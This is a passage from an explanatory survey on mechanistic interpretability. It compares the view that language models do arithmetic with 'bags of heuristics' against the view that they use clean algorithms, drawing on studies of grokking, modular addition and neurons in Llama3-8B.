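# Bags of heuristics versus clean algorithms in language models

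## What separates a bag of heuristics from an algorithm?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its rules aren't written by hand. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions improve, so researchers have to study the inside of the finished model to learn how it reaches an answer. This research is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field disagree about what kind of computation they find. One view is that a model that does a task well has learned a general procedure for it. The other is that the model has learned many narrow rules, none of which amounts to the procedure, and relies on their combined effect. This second picture is usually called a "bag of heuristics".

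Arithmetic is a convenient test because its right answers are not in dispute. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. A model could get 158 by recalling the whole line from its training text. It could also subtract digit by digit, borrowing to take 8 from 16, borrowing again to take 6 from 11, and keeping the 1 that remains in the hundreds. Or it could add up partial cues. The answer is even because both numbers are even, it lies between 150 and 180 given their rough sizes, and it ends in 8 because the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8. If each cue gives one point to every answer that fits it, 158, 168 and 178 tie at three points. A fourth cue, that the answer lies between 130 and 160, puts 158 ahead, although none of the four cues picks out 158 by itself.

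### The parts of a model, and how researchers test them

A model receives text as tokens, chunks that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. In Llama3-8B, the open model on which Nikankin and colleagues concentrate, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt has four: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, its running state (the technical term is residual stream), and a stack of layers updates that state one after another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the work of layer *i* as

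r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the running state, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention block consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, for instance from "68" to the equals sign. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron fires on some pattern in the running state and, when it fires, writes a fixed vector into that state, scaled by how strongly it fires. After the last layer the model converts the state at the final position into one output score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's preferred answer.

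Heads and neurons add their outputs to a shared sum, so the picture of cues that each give a point or two is fairly close to how the model works. For example, Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that fires when the result lies between 150 and 180. Such a neuron can slightly raise the logits of all the numbers in that range.

Researchers can test what a component contributes by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and seeing how the model gets worse. Zero is cruder because later layers may never receive that value in normal use. Activation patching instead replaces a component's activity with its activity from another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran their model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the activity of every component. They then ran another, such as "226 - 68 =", and replaced one component's activity with the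 stored version. If that component matters, the right answer, 158, should become less probable, and 38, the answer to the other prompt, should become more probable. Their measure averages two relative changes, the rise in the wrong answer's probability divided by its old probability and the fall in the right answer's probability divided by its new probability. If 38 went from 0.01 to 0.03 and 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the component would score (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5.

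Tests of this kind pick out a circuit, the subset of a model's components that carries out a given task. A circuit hypothesis goes further. It is a human-written account of which components do the task *and what each of them computes*: this head copies the second number to the final position, that neuron marks results between 150 and 180. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness:

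faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

The full score is the intact model's score, the circuit score is the model's score when only the circuit is left working, and the ablated score is its score when every component is ablated. Suppose the intact model gets 90 percent of a set of subtractions right, the circuit alone gets 74 percent, and the fully ablated model gets 10 percent. Faithfulness is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

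The unexplained part is the gap between what the full model does and what the circuit hypothesis reproduces. It can be much larger than the missing 0.20 in this example, because faithfulness includes whatever the remaining components do, whether or not anyone understands it. Nikankin and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.96 for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, averaged over the four basic operations. That circuit leaves out most attention heads but keeps every feed-forward layer whole. The score helps researchers locate the computation but doesn't explain what happens inside those layers, so the team then examined single neurons.

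A faithfulness score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, which outperformed the full model, and another with 0.07. The score also depends on the kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into an ablation, including whether to remove components or the connections between them, and what to replace them with. Some researchers use the word "faithfulness" for a different quantity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is a distance between the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign, so a perfect score is zero.

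A faithful circuit may still leave out components that do the same job in parallel. Arora and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit itself and apply the same formula to what remains. This measure is called completeness, and its ideal value is 0. Many different circuits can reach a given faithfulness, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be close to unique.

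### Three definitions

A *memorized association* is a stored link from one specific input to one specific output. It doesn't help with any other input, so storing 226 − 68 = 158 doesn't help a model answer 227 − 68. A complete table of subtractions with both numbers between 0 and 300 and no negative results takes 45,451 such links.

An *algorithm* is a procedure whose few steps apply in the same way to every input in its domain. Column subtraction with borrowing covers all 45,451 cases in a few lines of instruction, but it needs separate digits, which a model that receives 226 as one token does not get. An algorithm inside Llama3-8B therefore need not resemble a method taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues mention this use of whole-number tokens as a limit on their conclusions, since a model that takes in digits one by one might work differently.

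A *heuristic* is a narrow rule that responds to a simple cue in the input and favours certain answers, without carrying out the full correct rule. A *bag of heuristics* is a mechanism in which many separate heuristics each add a little support to some answers, and the answer with the most support wins. The contrast between heuristics and algorithms is older than language models. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) discusses how a player catches a ball. Experiments suggest that once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes his gaze on it, starts running and adjusts his speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. He reaches the ball without calculating its trajectory. The paper presents this as a simpler explanation than the suggestion that he behaves as if he had solved differential equations for the ball's flight. A heuristic in this tradition works alone and can be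 very effective, whereas in a bag no single heuristic settles the answer.

Studies of language models use the word "heuristic" with varying strictness. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) ask models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and define the term formally. A simple rule *f* is a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct comparison rule *g* on at least one pair of quantities. "Pick the larger numeral" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm over 1.2 m.

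Nikankin and colleagues define heuristics more loosely in their arithmetic study. They listed patterns by eye: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of results. If a pattern covers *k* prompts, they take the *k* prompts that activate a neuron most and count the neuron as an instance of the pattern when the two sets overlap by more than 60 percent. A rule can meet this test without ever being wrong. For example, the difference between two even numbers is always even. This rule is only incomplete, and the formal definition doesn't directly apply to it because it never picks one answer. The heuristics in the arithmetic study also belong to neurons that a researcher can switch off, whereas Sasaki and colleagues summarize the model's behavior and say that their summary does not single out the underlying mechanism.

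Their equations show how little may separate the two sides. In base-10 logarithms, the numerals in the example differ by log 110 − log 1.2, or about 1.96, which favours 110 cm. The units differ by log 0.01 − log 1 = −2, which favours 1.2 m. Either difference alone is a heuristic by the formal definition. Their sum, about −0.04, *is* the correct rule, and its sign gives the right answer for every pair of quantities. But reduce each cue to its direction, so that one counts +1 and the other −1, and they cancel. Adding up heuristics can thus yield an error-prone bag or the exact rule, depending on how finely each cue measures and how much weight it gets. (The models' preferences turned out to follow the coarse cues more closely than the exact sum.)

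The forum essay *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* defines a heuristic very loosely, as any local, interpretable and simple function that a model has learned from its training data. Its author concedes that practically anything can be decomposed into such functions if the bag is large enough. Under this definition, the term excludes no mechanism, so an algorithm also counts as a bag of heuristics.

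### What each view predicts

With the narrower definitions in place, the accounts do lead to different expectations.

| | Memorized associations | Bag of heuristics | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Failure | Success where the learned cues cover the case and agree | Success throughout the domain |
| Errors | On any pair missing from the store | In clusters, where cues are weak or conflict | Rare, and traceable to a faulty step |
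| Reuse in other tasks | None | Piecemeal | The procedure carries over as a unit |
| Length of a full description | Grows with the number of inputs | Grows with the number of rules | Short, however many inputs there are |

In practice, the evidence is rarely this clear, even from tests on new inputs. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for a model to have seen most of their products in training. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* describes models of two to twelve layers that all stayed below 1 percent accuracy on such products after standard fine-tuning. Those models weren't using a general method for multiplication, but we can't tell from their accuracy whether they had a lookup table with too few entries or a bag of heuristics with too few rules.

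Errors are more informative, provided that the common cases differ from the simple ones. In shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, a shift of 13 is the most common in ordinary text, but a shift of 1 takes the least work. A model that relies on rules fitted to frequent examples should therefore do best at 13, while one that moves letter by letter, with some chance of a slip at each move, should do best at 1. Readers who discussed the forum essay cited results for GPT-4 with written-out reasoning, in which accuracy spiked at 13 and was also higher on small shifts. One reader took this as a sign of a general method alongside heuristics. The essay's author replied that rules such as "a becomes b" and "b becomes c" would also produce the advantage on small shifts if the model could chain only a limited number of them.

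A low error rate also doesn't show whether a model has learned an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, ranks an illegal move first in about one of every 10,000 predictions. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that a bag of heuristics would explain even these rare errors, since a simple logical program would make none. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a neural network that implements a correct algorithm with noisy parts could also make occasional errors. Knowing which positions cause the errors would help, and the paper proposes investigating this as a next step.

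Nikankin and colleagues compared the important neurons for each pair of operations. On average, 54 percent of the neurons important for at least one operation were important for both. This overlap could reflect a partly shared procedure or a set of cues, some of which are useful for more than one operation. For example, the cue "the first number is above 200" is relevant to both addition and subtraction. Low overlap would not rule out an algorithm, because a general method for subtraction need not be useful for division.

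### A hard case

The remaining difference, the length of the description, does the most to separate the two views. One reader of the Othello report brought up an example that shows why, a standard electronic circuit that adds two binary numbers all at once instead of column by column. The carry makes this difficult. A carry enters a column if some column further right has a 1 in both numbers and every column in between has a 1 in at least one of them. The circuit has a separate check for each such pair of columns. For two eight-bit numbers, counting the overflow column on the left, that makes 36 checks, which run simultaneously before a last step combines their results with the digits.

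The rule for when a carry enters a column generates all 36 of the adder's checks, and would also generate the circuit for nine bits or nine hundred. The adder never errs on the numbers it can accept, though each check alone looks like a heuristic because it fires on a narrow pattern and gives no information about most of the sum. If being made of simple parts were enough to make a mechanism a bag of heuristics, the adder would be one. Requiring an algorithm to work on every input would also exclude the adder, since it has no wiring for nine-bit numbers.

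Complexity theorists call a family of circuits, one for each input size, *uniform* if a single program can generate every circuit in the family. Without that condition, each circuit could be an arbitrary list of answers. On this basis, the reader proposes that an algorithm for a parallel machine is a finite description of a fast circuit for every input size. A long list of apparent heuristics inside a network might then be an algorithm, if a short rule generates the list.

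The proposal has to be modified for language models, because a trained network has a single size and any finite set of rules can be described, if only by listing them. Researchers can still compare the length of the list with the length of the shortest description they have found. The adder's 36 checks can be summarized in one sentence, while 36 unrelated facts about numbers could hardly be shortened. By this measure, bags and algorithms differ only in degree. A mechanism that looks like a bag may also turn out to be closer to an algorithm if someone later finds a rule that covers its special cases.

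### One pass or many

All these claims concern an answer the model gives in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, with no intermediate writing. When a model writes out its steps, each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can repeat an operation, keep track of a borrow or go back and check. Sasaki and colleagues limited their analysis to short answers, but they also looked at sample outputs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. It often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions, though for easy comparisons it might just write that one quantity was clearly larger.

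A model that writes out a general procedure may still use heuristics within each forward pass. A commenter on the forum essay cited a theoretical result that even linear predictors, which are very simple models, can carry out any algorithm when they generate text step by step. Correct written steps are therefore weak evidence about what happens within a pass. A calculator call is even weaker evidence, because the subtraction then happens outside the model. The findings also may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026, which are far larger than the models studied. Nikankin and colleagues examined models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and Sasaki and colleagues examined models with 4 to 32 billion.

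## When does training produce a clean algorithm?

The clearest known case of an algorithm inside a network comes from very small models that learn only modular addition. In modular addition, a sum starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in large language models, to add with p = 113, and worked out how the models did it. Their main model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It receives each number as one token and answers in one pass.

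### Adding angles

Later papers call the method that they found the Clock, because it treats every number as an angle. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The model's embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, stores a as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b. With k = 1 and p = 12 these points are the hour marks on a clock face, 30 degrees apart. To add the two numbers the network has to add their angles, and two school identities let it do so:

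cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Both require multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention heads can do this, since a head multiplies the information it carries by a weight that itself depends on the input. The network then has to score each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

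For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this last step is a weighted sum of two values the network has already computed. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, however, the right answer barely wins. For 9 + 5 and k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1 while its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. The model therefore uses several frequencies at once and adds up their scores, so that the logit of c is roughly the sum over k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). With k = 5, consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart, which puts the neighbours of the right answer almost on the opposite side of the circle:

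| Candidate answer c | 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 | 5, 11 | 6, 10 | 7, 9 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score for k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The same thing happens in the real model, where an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The main model relied on five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four other models that started from different random weights relied on three or four, and the choice of frequencies varied.

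Nanda and colleagues backed this account with several kinds of evidence. A sum of five cosine waves, one for each key frequency, explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a single frequency. The ablations are stronger evidence. The team broke the logits down into waves of every frequency and deleted all but those at the key frequencies. The loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability, fell by 70 percent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Both values are tiny, so the model was practically perfect either way, but it clearly didn't need the deleted waves. When the team instead removed the ten directions through which the key frequencies reach the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

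### From memorized pairs to the Clock

The model did not use this method at first. It was trained on about 3,800 pairs, 30 percent of all those possible. It soon answered these correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this late and abrupt generalization *grokking*.

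Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, so they used two measures to look for traces of it in earlier versions of the model. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls once the Clock starts to work. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this removal. Excluded loss therefore stays low for a model that has memorized its data and rises as the model comes to depend on the Clock.

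The two measures divide training into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, excluded loss falls along with the ordinary training loss and restricted loss stays high, as expected if the model is only memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The Clock is forming, although the ordinary losses on training and test pairs barely move. In the cleanup phase, which lasts until about epoch 14,000, the memorized answers disappear and the test loss suddenly drops.

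So the jump in accuracy comes well after the algorithm begins to form. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which interferes with the general one until cleanup. The cleanup is probably caused by weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step. Once two mechanisms both fit the data, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights, which here is the Clock. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that grokking typically comes with a drop in the model's internal complexity, one measure of which is description length. This fits the idea that algorithms have short descriptions.

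### The Pizza, and what it has in common with the Clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that training can find more than one algorithm for addition on a circle. They trained similar networks with p = 59, and in one variant they fixed the attention weights so that the heads could no longer multiply. That network still learned the task, using a method the paper calls the Pizza.

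The Pizza also begins by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point midway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. So does the midpoint of 8 and 6, while the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, exactly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, and every other answer has a line of its own. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. For this it needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The resulting score is

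|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 5 the factor is 0.5. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, it is 0, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough that their factor is near 0. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, 91.4 percent with three, and 100 percent with six.

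The Pizza has features of both a bag of heuristics and an algorithm. A single circle gives wrong answers on a predictable set of pairs, so it is a heuristic by Sasaki and colleagues' strict definition, and the network gets its accuracy by adding up the outputs of several circles. But one short formula generates all the main circles, just as one rule generates all the checks in the binary adder, so the Pizza as a whole is an algorithm with fallible parts.

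Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously. One-layer models mostly learned the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider models, attention had to be stronger before the Clock became the more common method. Some networks may combine the two methods, and others fit neither. Among one-layer transformers that answered every held-out pair correctly, only 34 percent had circular embeddings, which confirms that accuracy alone doesn't reveal a network's method. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves for later analysis. Many of these runs had artificially weakened attention, so the 34 percent is weak evidence of how often standard transformers learn the Clock.

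McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variety is superficial. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a remainder for a large modulus from remainders for smaller ones that have no common factor. For example, the answer to 9 + 5 on the clock leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 (so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11) and remainder 2 when divided by 4 (so it is 2, 6 or 10). Only 2 is on both lists. A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't allow such exact lists, but a neuron tuned to one frequency fires for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and groups from different frequencies share few answers besides the right one. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of computing such groups and adding up the results.

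The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, the number that suffices grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, the paper's formula gives 12 frequencies for an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than half the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, it gives only 17. The models of Nanda and colleagues used three to five. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli and found that the number grew logarithmically. Their proofs assume that each neuron follows a single cosine wave, which they report describes networks with one to four layers well. This general template doesn't specify how a given network carries out the steps, but it does rule out a lookup table, whose length would grow with the square of the modulus.

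### Where ordinary training stalls

Training is more likely to produce a clean algorithm for modular addition with small numbers than for multiplication of longer numbers. The University of Chicago work discussed earlier indicated how hard the latter is, with models stuck below 1 percent accuracy. Two studies have looked at how this failure happens.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95 percent for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to around 10 percent in the middle. This U shape is hard to reconcile with a model that multiplies column by column and makes occasional errors, because those errors would build up through the carries and make the first digit the least accurate.

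The paper's explanation is that models learn rules that use as few input digits as possible. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the final 2 follows from 8 × 9 = 72 alone, and the leading 1 follows, in this case, from 40 × 30 = 1200. But the 7 in the tens column depends on all four input digits, because 8 × 3 and 4 × 9 add up to 60, and the 7 carried over from 72 makes 67. Deng and colleagues set all but a few input digits to zero and counted how often the product still had the right digit in each place. The best rules with few digits did well at both ends of the answer and badly in the middle, the same U shape as the models' accuracy.

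In a further test, they multiplied every product by 4, so that models had to learn 13 × 10 = 520. These models did about as well as models that learned ordinary multiplication. When the task was to give only the last digit of the product, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Llama. Difficulty seems to depend on how many different answers are possible and hardly at all on whether the equation is true. We would expect this if the models learn symbol patterns, but a network that computes products could presumably also learn to multiply the result by 4.

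Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn "a cascade of simple, hierarchically-learned symbolic shortcuts" instead of an algorithm. They infer this from accuracy figures and properties of the task, without looking inside the models. Their account of the order of learning is also partly a prediction that the middle of the curve should rise as training continues. Researchers can study that order more directly using checkpoints saved during training, such as those of the open Pythia models.

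Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the internals of two-layer transformers they had trained from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer one digit at a time, starting with the units, with a separate forward pass for each digit. After ordinary training, they got about 81 percent of the digits right but almost no complete answers. They learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, and the third-lowest later. The loss on the other four never fell.

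To get a digit right, a model needs a running total. In 48 × 39 the totals are 72 for the units, 67 for the tens (24 + 36 plus the carried 7) and 18 for the hundreds (12 plus the carried 6). The last digit of each total goes into the answer and the rest carries over, so each total contains everything the model needs from the lower columns. When Bai and colleagues changed single input digits in the failed model, the middle digits of its answer were unaffected by some of the input digits they should depend on. They think training had settled into a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves, in which these longer-range connections were missing.

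Two remedies worked on the same small architecture. The first was implicit chain of thought, in which the training examples initially include the written working. Each epoch then removes eight more tokens from the start of the working until only the question and answer remain. The trained model got every test product right without writing any steps. The second remedy added another training target, which required two attention heads to predict the running total at each digit. This gave 99 percent accuracy with no written working at any stage. The small network can therefore hold a method for multiplying, but ordinary training doesn't produce one.

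Bai and colleagues traced part of the method used by the model trained with implicit chain of thought. Heads in the first layer attend to one digit from each number and store information about the pair at an earlier position in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed for the next digit. The model also encodes digits by Fourier features with periods 10, 5 and 2, which is related to an encoding reported in general-purpose language models. The failed model showed no such pattern.

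These results also make the U shape weaker evidence that a model has no algorithm. The model that reached 99 percent accuracy also learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, and its attention patterns resembled those of the model trained with implicit chain of thought. A model can evidently start with the easy digits and still end up with a general method, so we can't tell from a half-trained model where training would lead with the right help.

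*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. It argues that long multiplication consists of local steps, and that the distant connections arise only because transformers receive numbers as a line of digits. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, a network that repeats one local operation can multiply with 321 parameters. This shows that the task has a compact solution. But the researchers supply the grid, and the hard part for a language model is finding such an arrangement itself.

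### Reusing a circuit in a second task

A network that has learned a procedure, not just a list of cases, should be able to use it in a new setting. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested this in *Assign and Add* by combining modular addition with variables. A two-layer transformer received sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19" and had to give the sum modulo 59, which here is 36. Some additions used two numbers, some used a number and a variable, and some used two variables.

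The training data left out about 30 percent of the number pairs in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 wherever c stood for 1. Certain variables also never appeared as the first or as the second number in a sum. The trained model still correctly answered 99.4 percent of sums with unseen pairs and 99.6 percent of sums with variables in new places.

The mechanism explains this success. The first layer attaches to each assigned number the name of its variable, and to the equals sign the names used in the sum. The second layer matches these names and copies the corresponding numbers to the equals sign. The feed-forward layer that follows receives nearly the same input whether a number came from a variable or stood in the sum itself. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the part of the network that does the adding and ran it on all pairs of numbers, it got 99.94 percent right. Its neurons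 follow the cosine waves known from earlier work on modular addition.

This is a good example of a procedure that carries over as a unit. During training, the model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables, so variable lookup could feed into an addition circuit that already existed. However, the detailed analysis covers only one training run. The model also saw all three kinds of sums from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that a circuit learned for one task will serve another that appears only later.

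### Which conditions have experiments tested?

Help with the intermediate steps has been tested most cleanly. Bai and colleagues kept the architecture and the 80,800 products the same, and accuracy rose from about 1 percent to 100 percent when the training text included the working and then phased it out. Deng and colleagues found that steps also help when they remain visible. Accuracy on multiplication was 73 percent without written steps, 86 percent with the usual school method and 98 percent with Egyptian multiplication, which takes eight steps in their version. Repeated addition reached 91 percent with as many steps as the school method, so the number of steps isn't the only thing that matters.

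Results on data coverage are less uniform. In the *Assign and Add* setting, the model had to see about a quarter of all number pairs before it could add the others. Sums with two variables also had to be at least a fifth as common as sums with none, otherwise the model did not handle them reliably even though it had the adding circuit. More data can also remove the memorization phase. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough pairs, training and test loss fell together, without grokking. In multiplication, by contrast, Deng and colleagues found the U shape both with 6,480 examples and with ten times as many. But even the larger set covers less than a thousandth of a percent of all pairs of five-digit numbers, so far more data might still help. Bai and colleagues mention another group's model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 percent on multiplication after fine-tuning. Yet Bai and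 colleagues themselves used only 80,800 products, a tenth of a percent of the possible ones, and this was enough with the right training. How much coverage a model needs seems to depend on how much else guides it towards the rule.

Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of regularization, which includes weight decay and other pressures towards simpler networks. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any regularization their models did not grok. They also cite researchers who argue that grokking can occur without explicit regularization. These experiments used small networks trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. How much weight decay helps with arithmetic in a large language model, which learns it incidentally from ordinary text, is an open question.

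Depth affects which solution a network finds more than whether it finds one. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, only 6 to 12 percent of successful transformers with two to four layers had circular embeddings, a far smaller share than with one layer. McCracken and colleagues report that a simple network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, or 56 for p = 113. With more layers or a learned embedding, it uses far fewer, which points towards a shorter description. For multiplication, going from 2 to 12 layers made no difference under ordinary training.

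None of these studies isolates the effect of how numbers are split into tokens. In the work on modular addition, every number is one token. Deng and colleagues put spaces between the digits so that each became a separate token, and Bai and colleagues fed in single digits in reverse order. The clean algorithms mostly come from studies that used whole-number tokens, and the failures from studies that used digits, but the tasks also differ, and modular addition never requires a carry. To separate the effect of tokenization from that of the task, someone would have to train the same network on the same sums under both schemes.

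## What is the evidence that language models do arithmetic with narrow rules?

The clean algorithms described so far come from small networks trained on a single task. A general-purpose language model's training text contains sums only occasionally. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the method that such models learn. They took four open pre-trained models, with no further training in arithmetic, and gave them prompts with two whole numbers between 0 and 300. The answer had to fit into one token, which excluded negative results and large products. Division dropped the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11.

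The models differ greatly in how many of these prompts they get right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores overstate how well the two weaker models divide, because about half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues work mainly with Llama3-8B and report similar findings for the other three models. The two Llama models matter most here, since nobody would expect a model that gets 4 percent of subtractions right to have a general method for subtraction.

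### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

To find the circuit, the team ran the patching experiments described earlier on 100 prompts per operation that the model answered correctly, and kept another 100 per operation to check the result. The feed-forward layers mattered more than the attention heads. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20.

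Three attention heads take part in all four operations. One copies information to the equals sign from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. Blocking any earlier flow of information into those three positions did not change performance. So each head carries information about a single token, and the model must combine 226 with 68 after that information reaches the equals sign.

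The team then trained a simple classifier for each layer and position to read the answer from the model's running state. The classifiers were accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. In these layers the circuit consists almost entirely of feed-forward blocks, which suggests that the neurons in those blocks produce the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons and ranked them by their effect on the model's answer, which was large for only a few. For each arithmetic operation, they kept the top 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, about 1.5 percent of each layer, and set the rest to their average activations. The reduced model's faithfulness to the original remained high. This left 3,200 neurons per operation, few enough to examine for patterns.

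A reduced model can have high faithfulness without getting nearly all the sums right. The score for each prompt is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 24 and a wrong one 25, for a ratio of 0.96, and the ratio is 0.60 when every component is ablated. Faithfulness on this prompt is then (0.96 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.90, although the circuit gives the wrong answer. High faithfulness therefore shows that the circuit strongly supports the right answer. The team later removed neurons and counted mistakes to test whether that answer also had the highest logit.

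### Following "226 - 68 =" through the model

The first feed-forward layer adds information to each number separately. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226. Another fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. The attention heads can then move this information to the equals sign.

In layer 16, neuron 360 appears to respond to a second number that ends in 8. To see what a neuron contributes when it fires, Nikankin and colleagues converted the vector it writes into logits for the number tokens. For neuron 360, the tokens with the highest logits include 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with 158 or with each other. The researchers call such a neuron an *indirect heuristic*. It responds to one of the two numbers and probably leaves a signal that neurons in later layers can use.

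The neuron for results between 150 and 180, mentioned earlier, is number 12439 in layer 24. It is a *direct heuristic* because it responds to both numbers together and makes answers that fit its pattern more likely. The pattern covers 4,216 of the 45,451 possible subtractions, far too many for the neuron to be a memorized association or to determine the answer by itself.

Other important subtraction neurons should contribute little to this prompt. One in layer 29 favours multiples of 8, such as 192 and 384, but 158 is not a multiple of 8. Another, in layer 30, fires when the two numbers are equal and favours 0. A different subtraction would activate a different mix of neurons. These matching neurons are only examples from the bag, and they don't fully explain why the model answers 158 rather than 157 or 168.

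### Sorting neurons into types

The team looked at plots of when each neuron fires, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and drew up a list of five types of heuristic:

| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or result within an interval | An addition neuron that favours 250 to 259 |
| Remainder | A number or result with a fixed remainder | A multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, which favours 585, 936 and 546 |
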